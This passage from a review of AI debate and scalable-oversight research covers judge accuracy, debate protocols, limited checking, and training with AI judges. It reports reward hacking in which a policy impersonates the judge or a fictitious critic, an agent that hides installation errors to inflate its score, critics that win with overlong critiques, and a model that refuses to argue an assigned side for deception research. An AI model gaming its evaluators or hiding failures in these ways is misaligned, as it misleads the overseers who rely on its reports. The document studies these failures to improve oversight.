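
Results for AI judges were mixed. Of the proprietary models judging without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Given such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after. But a model told to play someone with a false belief may just be following that instruction, so this is weak evidence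 about how models change their minds.

The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests a difference between people and machines. A simpler explanation, which the authors also consider, is that the people didn't know the facts and most of the models did. Debate would then have helped mainly by supplying missing information, as it did for judges who could not see the story. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions equally unfamiliar to both kinds of judge.

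### How assigned sides can give the answer away

Assigning one debater the correct answer requires the ground-truth label. It also means the judge knows that one of the two answers is correct, which a real overseer would not know.

In an earlier experiment, Elasky and Nakasako let two debaters each propose an answer, so both could be wrong. When two confident debaters answered each other's objections, the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right. An experiment in which one side is always right cannot reveal this failure. Compared with judging without a transcript, debate changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Two separate consultancies changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

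The way a debater argues can also reveal the answer, because a model trained to be honest may concede or argue badly when assigned the wrong side. Researchers at New York University ran into this problem when they asked non-programmers to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong answer. On harder questions, Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes on both sides, and it refused to help when the prompt hinted at deception. While testing prompts, the researchers kept seeing differences in style or formatting between the honest and dishonest debaters. The judges were often right even with a single consultant, which suggested that the dishonest consultants were unconvincing. The researchers abandoned the project after two small pilots and did not count the outcome as evidence against debate.

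Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured how debaters' own opinions affect their persuasiveness in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions with no agreed answer, and first asked four models repeatedly for their views. All four were more persuasive when defending a position they had endorsed. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

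The second finding makes it less likely that the models were simply arguing badly for positions they rejected. The judge's own opinions may explain the first finding. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. A debater arguing for its own view may therefore often have been arguing for the judge's view too. The study shows that a debater's beliefs and its success are linked, but it doesn't show that false advocacy is easy to detect.

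Consultancy is also a poor baseline when the consultant is assigned a side. Sudhir and colleagues observe that if debate beats it, this shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one.

### Letting the models choose

Open formats avoid forcing a model to argue for a false answer. In open consultancy, the model picks an answer and defends it. In Kenton and colleagues' (2024) version of open debate, one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it. For this comparison, they used only existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen itself.

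The strong model chose the correct answer on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions. Judges usually agreed with an open consultant, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate they caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, so overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and for weaker judges it was worse. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to withhold reward from a correct one.

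Elasky and colleagues went further by letting the critic agree with the policy. This avoids invented objections to correct solutions, but it also removes most of the conflict that debate is supposed to rely on. Michael commented that this sounds more like an elaborate grading procedure than adversarial debate, and that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models under both kinds of rules.

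Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with collaboration in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models that initially disagree look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then decides. On difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate between fixed positions.

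The judge had almost no influence on the 62.1% accuracy. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in at least 99.5% of those. In each pair, one model was more accurate on every dataset, and the simpler rule of always trusting that model would have been right slightly more often, 64.6% of the time.

The experimenters also used the true answers to choose the questions, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two models was right. A real overseer can see that two models disagree but can't tell whether either is correct. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50% on these questions, so debate's score should be compared with that. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable and follow instructions, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would make the method fail.

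Assigning sides ensures that the judge sees a false case, but the model arguing it may be bad at deception. Open formats use each model's sincere answer, so they reveal little about a deceptive model. Training debaters to win could make them better at deception, and a later section covers experiments that train debaters this way.

### When the task is too easy

An oversight experiment can also be uninformative if its questions come from a saturated benchmark, one where models get nearly everything right apart from questions with faulty labels. If the policy solves 98% of the problems, a judge that approves every solution is 98% accurate. Only 20 of every 1,000 solutions are real mistakes for the judge to catch, and if 2% of the labels are wrong, about 20 correct solutions will also be marked as mistakes.

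Elasky and colleagues rejected four datasets for this reason, including the first version of ARC-AGI and a set of basic programming problems called HumanEval+. They rejected three others because too many labels were wrong. In one of these, BigCodeBench, the debates exposed cases where the tests did not match the written task. A critic that disagrees with a label is sometimes right, but the experiment will still score it as wrong.

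Macro-F1 gives more weight to the few mistakes on an easy benchmark, but the number of mistakes is still small. Harder questions produce more mistakes, but if the debaters can't find the answer either, the arguments on both sides will be poor, as the New York University group found. A good test of debate needs questions that the debaters can usually answer but the judge usually can't. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were close to this for the Gemini pairing, but they will eventually be too easy for stronger judges as well.

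### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure of an agent's incentive to be truthful by running each protocol twice for every question. They told the agent to defend the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other.

They replaced the logarithms in the original formula with a version that avoids infinite values when a probability is zero:

score = 2 × (probability given to the true answer when defended − probability given to the false answer when defended)

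The score ranges from −2 to 2. If a judge assigns 90% probability to the true answer after hearing it defended, and 60% to the false answer after hearing that one defended, the protocol scores 0.6.

A judge with no assistance can be scored in the same way, by imagining that the agent's reward depends on whether the agent picks the answer the judge already favours. This puts debate, consultancy and no assistance on one scale, without having to decide how often a consultant should lie.

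In a small trial with 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the unaided judge scored 1.24. With the four versions of debate, it scored between 1.37 and 1.42. When it read a single argument for one answer, which the researchers treat as a simple model of RLHF, it scored 1.23. With consultancy, in which it could also ask questions, it scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Questioning a determined advocate apparently made this judge easier to mislead. Debate's large lead over consultancy is therefore weak evidence that debate is useful, and its lead over no assistance was much smaller.

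The measure still depends on how well a model can lie when told to. If the agent argues weakly for false answers, the judge will give them low probabilities and the protocol will look better than it is. Averages can also hide rare failures. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores too, since a capable system might need only one successful deception, such as getting vulnerable code past review.

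## Does a limited right to check help the judge?

Most real overseers have more access than a blind judge and less than one who can read everything. They can open a file, rerun a test or ask an expert, but only a few times. In a small experiment from 2026 that varied the number of checks, giving judges a few made them perform worse. Theoretical results are much more favorable, largely because a debater, rather than the judge, chooses what to check in those protocols.

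### Questions about invented worlds

The experiment used three fictional continents, so no model could know the facts from training. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a page describing each. The experimenter then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy relative to its rival's.

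Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both with access to the description, debated each question over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the finished transcript. It could send a fixed number of queries to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each query had to ask whether the description supported an assertion from the debate, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

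Three debates per question produced 318 transcripts. Both judges decided them with 0, 1, 2 and 5 questions allowed, and the 70B judge also decided 39 transcripts with 20 allowed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

A single question raised the 70B judge's errors from 6 to 28. The difference is probably too large to be chance, even though the 318 transcripts cover only 106 distinct questions. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be noise. The perfect score with 20 questions is also weak evidence, because if the true error rate were still 5.3%, a judge would get all 39 transcripts right about 12% of the time.

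The experimenter read the transcripts that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two main causes of the errors. Sometimes the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle wrongly rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty without dispute. The text recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In other cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the oracle's confirmation made that debater seem more trustworthy.

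Faulty replies accounted for about 60% of these reversals for the 70B judge, while true but irrelevant replies accounted for about 80% for the 8B judge. A more accurate oracle would therefore have helped the larger judge, but perhaps not enough to make asking questions worthwhile. If the 60% applies when one question is allowed, accurate replies would have prevented about 13 of the 22 additional errors, leaving about 15 errors in total, compared with 6 when the judge could not ask questions.

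### Did the transcripts give the answer away?

An error rate of 1.9% is surprisingly low for a judge that knows nothing about the world under discussion. In the experiments with hidden stories, judges were wrong after 12% to 24% of debates.

One possible reason is that the answers gave clues. In the blockade question, the correct answer gives a date and a percentage, while the wrong one is vaguer. A judge might have picked the more specific answer without any debate. The experiment had no control for this, such as a judge that saw only the question and the two answers. This omission matters because the judge in Radhakrishnan's control of this kind got two thirds of the QuALITY questions right.

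The dishonest debater may also have conceded too much. In the published sample debate, it accepted its opponent's main facts and disputed only their importance, calling a production figure misleading and a loss of revenue temporary. The judge therefore heard from both sides that the facts favoured the honest debater. This could mean that debate worked, since it is meant to make false positions harder to defend, or that Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by 2026, was bad at deception. The 8B judge was wrong almost ten times as often on the same transcripts, so the signs of the right answer were not obvious to every judge.

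The low error rate also makes the experiment a poor test of checking. Without checks, the 70B judge got only 6 of 318 verdicts wrong, so almost any source of noise would have increased its errors. The 8B judge made 59 errors without checks and did not improve with them, but it was also bad at choosing questions. A fairer test would use debates that leave a competent judge unsure.

### Letting the opponent choose the check

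The judges in that experiment decided what to ask and what the reply implied. In most theoretical debate protocols, the opponent chooses which step to check, and the rules set in advance who wins if the step is right and who wins if it is wrong. A dishonest debater then gains nothing from stating an irrelevant truth, because an honest opponent won't choose to check it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program, written by one debater and reviewed by the other:

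1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and defends the value.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up the version number. This requires far less time and skill than reviewing the whole change.

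Theorists also use "oracle" to mean human judgement itself, which they treat as a black box that answers yes or no. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument. The other, Bob, points to a mistake, and the judge examines only that step. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the argument is. The honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

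The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one for a methodological flaw. She estimates that a person would agree about the flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the conclusion is. If changing the probability of every judgement by at most one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of ratings grows with K². It does not depend on the length of the argument, but with K = 1 the paper's formula still requires about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, because the judge must detect errors as small as 1 in 600. The constants in the formula were chosen to make a proof work,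 and a practical version could probably use far fewer ratings.

The judge also has to tolerate small errors in Alice's estimates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. So even when the verdict is correct, the debate may have influenced the judge in other ways.

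The main restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could fully verify, given enough time. Both debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, which is a serious gap for a theory of human oversight.

### Counting what the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the input and transcript a judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

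log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 of which only identify the single logical step that the judge then checks. More generally, for an input of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. This is a little too optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on the entire input, and harder problems can require more. For a circuit with a million cubed gates, the formula would give 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

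The result that the judge can read so little depends on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge decides, the transcript can be as long as the circuit, and the judge makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list debaters with limited computing power and judges that are themselves opaque language models as open problems. They also ask whether debates between real models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

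### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited computing power matters because Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To identify a false one, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method does this efficiently for large enough numbers. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

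In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question for a human to answer. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice can't exploit this estimate because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

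An honest Alice can win if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. He doesn't need vastly more computation than she does if each step has few subclaims, but the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims per step, which is about a billion for ten.

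Some correct arguments lose under these rules because they are too fragile. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, it is 1/4,096, which could be hard to detect in a noisy training run.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that, even when nobody has labels, developers using the protocol could tell whether training had succeeded from Alice's average payoff, which stays below a known threshold if she cannot make good arguments. But this only works if Bob has learned to play well, because a dishonest Alice could also score highly against a weak Bob.

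An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined as authors.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her subclaims at random, with weights that depend on the argument's structure. He doesn't need to estimate probabilities or find the error.

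Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a topic are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Checking one of those papers at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of revealing an error, and checking 11 independent picks raises that minimum to about 96%. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. Bob can point this out, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

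The number of runs needed rises quickly when subclaims have subclaims of their own. With five levels and the same sensitivity at each, one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,070 runs, each ending in one human judgement. Checking every statement at the lowest level, with 99 subclaims per step, would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

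This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same argument. This limit counts both the judge's checks and Bob's attempts to predict human judgements. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement in the example above, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion statements.

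If an argument has enough redundancy, the judge may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. They use a single model and require its conclusion to hold even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements changed. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgements, whose size grows roughly as 1/ε. For example, suppose the conclusion can be wrong only if more than 1% of the judgements are wrong. If it is wrong, 300 random checks would find a wrong judgement with about 95% probability.

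The judge must also verify the steps between those judgements, and the protocols use cryptographic techniques for this. These techniques require the whole computation to be specified precisely, which is rarely possible for a legal or scientific argument in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues note that without redundancy or some other special structure, the judge might have to check every judgement, because a single wrong one could change the conclusion.

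### When a check gives the wrong result

These protocols mostly treat the final check as correct, whereas the oracle for the fictional worlds was sometimes wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models checks that can be wrong. In its model, a person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all of them about 77% of the time when there are five, but only about 36% of the time when there are 20.

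The model also requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the other side says. In the paper's example, someone looks for clashes in a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. With 50 requirements, this finds an existing clash at least 2% of the time. The judges of the fictional worlds had no such guarantee. A true but irrelevant statement from a dishonest debater passes every check, so confirming it should not have counted as evidence.

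Wrong verdicts may do more damage in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts without ever seeing the labels. For some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labels, the best methods are eventually wrong about as often as the labels are. The d × k result is a worst case for constructed problems, so it doesn't show how sensitive language models are to wrong verdicts, but it is a reason to count the errors a checking procedure introduces as well as those it prevents.

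### Judges that run code

A program can sometimes provide a more reliable check than another model. For example, a judge that can run code can count the words in a response that is supposed to stay under 200. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) studied judges with tools such as code execution and web search. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that Findeis and colleagues found consistent gains, whose size depended on the task.

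Xu and colleagues went further and trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to decide when to use code. It can write a Python program, read the output and continue reasoning, with up to three runs per verdict. During training, the judge received no reward for a wrong verdict. It received full reward for a correct verdict only if it followed the required format, stayed within the three-run limit and wrote code that ran without errors. Otherwise, it received a tenth of the full reward for a correct verdict. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, it also had to use no code to receive full reward.

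On seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when comparing two. With 8 billion parameters, it reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at picking the best response from a longer list. The judges were trained differently, so these comparisons don't show how much using code helped.

This training depended on labels. The roughly 26,000 training examples included human preferences and pairs of responses that the researchers had compared with known solutions or checked with a program. TIR-Judge did not see a reference answer during evaluation, but it had learned from many correct verdicts. This design is reasonable if the judge will supervise similar tasks, but it does not show how to train a judge where no correct verdicts are available.

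Tools can also make an oversight experiment too easy. A judge with Python could use one line of code to count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and would not need a critic to find the mistake in the policy's solution. Running a program doesn't help much with a disagreement about whether an essay is fair. A successful run also shows only what that program did, so a judge that tests something irrelevant can make the same mistake as the judges who confirmed irrelevant facts about the fictional worlds.

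### Rewarding a clean log

In the setups so far, the judge has known what was in dispute, but an evaluator in ordinary RLHF may not know that there is anything to check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the policy sees everything but the evaluator sees only part of it.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. Suppose the true values are 0 for skipping the package, −5 for a visible failure and −6 for a hidden one, which is worse because the user doesn't know about it. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure gives it an expected value of

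0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's score from −5 to −0.6, although the real outcome is worse. If the evaluator instead put the chance of a hidden error at 90%, a log with no visible error would score −5.4, and the agent would do better to leave the error visible.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than an ideal policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than it would the ideal one. Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For instance, an agent might fill the log with unwanted details to prove that an installation succeeded.

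They prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would not have scored best, the learned policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data and that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It also assumes that the evaluator tends to prefer whichever outcome seems better on average, given the evaluator's beliefs. They expect that real evaluators, who are less consistent, would make matters no better.

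The problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves, but then there would be little need for feedback. A more practical approach is to account for the evaluator's beliefs when learning from their choices. This produced the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, though one of the three was by luck. It cannot always work, because different goals can lead an evaluator to make the same choices.

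Lang and colleagues also mention combining many evaluations that take little effort with a few based on full information. In the installation example, the penalty matters as much as the number of checks. If an inspector opens the full record at random and scores a hidden failure at its true value of −6, hiding errors still raises the agent's expected score unless the inspector checks more than 81% of silent logs. If a discovered hidden failure scores −100 instead, checking 5% is enough. But such a penalty requires a reliable check, since a false alarm would also take 100 points from an honest agent.

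## Can training work when only the experimenter has the answers?

In most of the debates described so far, the models stayed fixed. When the judge's verdict becomes a reward, the policy adapts to whatever the judge approves, including answers it approves by mistake. A Google DeepMind study from August 2026 (Kenton et al.) is the best evidence that training can still work when the reward uses no labels. On competition mathematics, a policy trained only on a judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge and became less accurate. A policy trained against a critic reached a slightly higher accuracy and kept it. Two other studies from 2026 also found that a critic can help the policy, but they raise doubts about what the critic learns and whether it needs training.

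### From verdict to reward

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The researchers used half for training and half for validation. The policy started slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it.

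1. The policy reasons in private, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the visible solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The policy's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the policy, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The single-player baseline has no critic. In the RLVR comparison run, an answer checker replaces the judge.

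Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy, but all eight come from one model, so averaging can't remove a bias they share. Even panels of different models may not solve this. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in group accuracy from combining several AI judges.

Truth affects these rewards only through the judge. A critic that confirms a correct solution and convinces the judge earns nothing. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but training on this reward had the opposite effect. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

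Training with the reward also overrode harmful instructions. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the policy to hide a mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. Early in training, one response included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, the policy ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A prompt is probably easier to override than a tendency acquired in training.

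*RLAC* (2025) uses a different rule, which makes the reward depend on the truth. Its critic proposes a specific failure, such as a test case, and earns a reward only if an external validator confirms it. This should discourage invented objections, but it requires a validator. Training can also fail even with a source of labels. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, with much larger models labelling claims as true or false. The players still settled into degenerate strategies. Guan and Hou argue that scale is not the only cause, but they started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

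### Measuring whether the judge still works

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues track the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the labels. The MCC is calculated from four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

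MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the policy learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
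| Before | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.75 | 81% | 0.53 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well. The judge's accuracy falls by only 9 points because most solutions are correct, but its MCC falls by more than half. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

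A lower MCC doesn't prove hacking, though. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, so the judge could do worse without any manipulation. But in the single-player runs the policy's own accuracy also fell, which this explanation can't account for.

### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC declined. The policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

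One published example concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 during the day, in that order. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but she may have typed it already, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all 128 choices gives the correct answer, 704. The judge accepted the policy's solution, which included remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", although that run had no critic called Bob.

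With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The policy's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. The policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it no longer impersonated the judge.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. In the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The policy therefore had less opportunity to learn to hack the judge in the same number of steps. A single-player run slowed in the same way would help separate the effect of the critic from that of slower training, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, since slower training alone would not obviously raise it.

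### What the 45% means

Kenton and colleagues summarise the gain as 45% performance gap recovered. The peak validation accuracies were 0.7263 for the single-player baseline, 0.7474 for debate and 0.7730 for RLVR:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45.

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points, while training on the true answers gained 4.7. Both gains are measured from a floor set by the baseline, a strong policy trained with RLAIF, at its best checkpoint. In weak-to-strong training, the subject of the next section, the floor is usually the weak supervisor's own performance, so the percentages of the gap recovered are not comparable. If the floor here were the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the baseline would already recover 56% of the gap and debate would recover 76%.

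The ratio is also imprecise because the gap is small and the RLVR ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were at the lower end of its reported interval, 0.7585, debate would recover 66% of the gap instead of 45%. The authors acknowledge that their estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

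Accuracy can also rise without the policy learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models with AI judges on grade-school mathematics. In one pairing, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points, but accuracy on the model's single preferred answer rose by only 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The model had mostly learned to give the answers it already preferred more consistently. A similar comparison for the debate runs would show how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

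### Finding the peak requires labels

Kenton and colleagues used the validation labels to find the peaks they compared. For each run, they calculated accuracy over a moving window and chose the step where the lower bound of the estimate was highest. They then pooled the results from the chosen windows of three baseline runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run.

The baseline and debate runs used no labels in the reward, but their reported peaks still depend on labels. Each peak estimates the performance of the best model that the method produced during training. That model may be better than the one a developer without labels would end up using.

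Using the same validation results to choose a checkpoint and to score it also makes the score too high. Suppose a run stays at a true accuracy of 74%, and the researchers take 20 independent measurements, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The highest measurement will be about 1.3 points too high on average. This bias raises the scores of all three methods, but it may favour debate slightly, because a run that stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky measurement than one that quickly declines. Scoring the chosen checkpoints on a third set of problems would remove the bias.

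Kenton and colleagues can fairly reply that the higher peak is not their main result. A method that stays near its peak is more useful to a developer without labels than one that reaches a good checkpoint and then gets worse. On this view, needing labels to find the peak is an argument for debate.

The most important comparison is then between accuracies late in training. Debate is clearly more accurate there in the published curves, but the paper's statistical comparison covers only the peaks. The steady accuracy also depended on labels in a less obvious way, because they helped the researchers see that critiques needed a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, so the exact number doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

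A developer without labels could also choose a checkpoint by a fixed rule. To avoid hand-picking, *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, scores every checkpoint on new questions with the same judge that supplied the training reward, and picks the highest. This is sensible if the judge remains reliable, but under reward hacking the rule would favour the most hacked checkpoint. In one of Wang's pairings, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. New questions offer little protection if the same tricks work on them, and Kenton and colleagues found that hacking carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did.

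*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids a validation set by combining the rewards in the training log with the model's uncertainty about its hardest examples. It reports gains of up to 7.5% on reasoning benchmarks. But rewards from a hacked judge could mislead this method too.

Kenton and colleagues' own experiment contains a partial alternative that needs no labels. They took checkpoints of the policy and the critic from different points in training and had them debate one another. Later versions beat earlier ones at first, but this pattern faded after about 40% of training, when validation accuracy also levelled off. The test shows roughly when the players stop improving against each other, but they could also stop improving after learning to play badly.

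### When the critic hacks the judge

Adding a critic means that a second party can mislead the judge. Without word limits, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They therefore penalised critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded the word limit, but did not restrict the critic's private reasoning.

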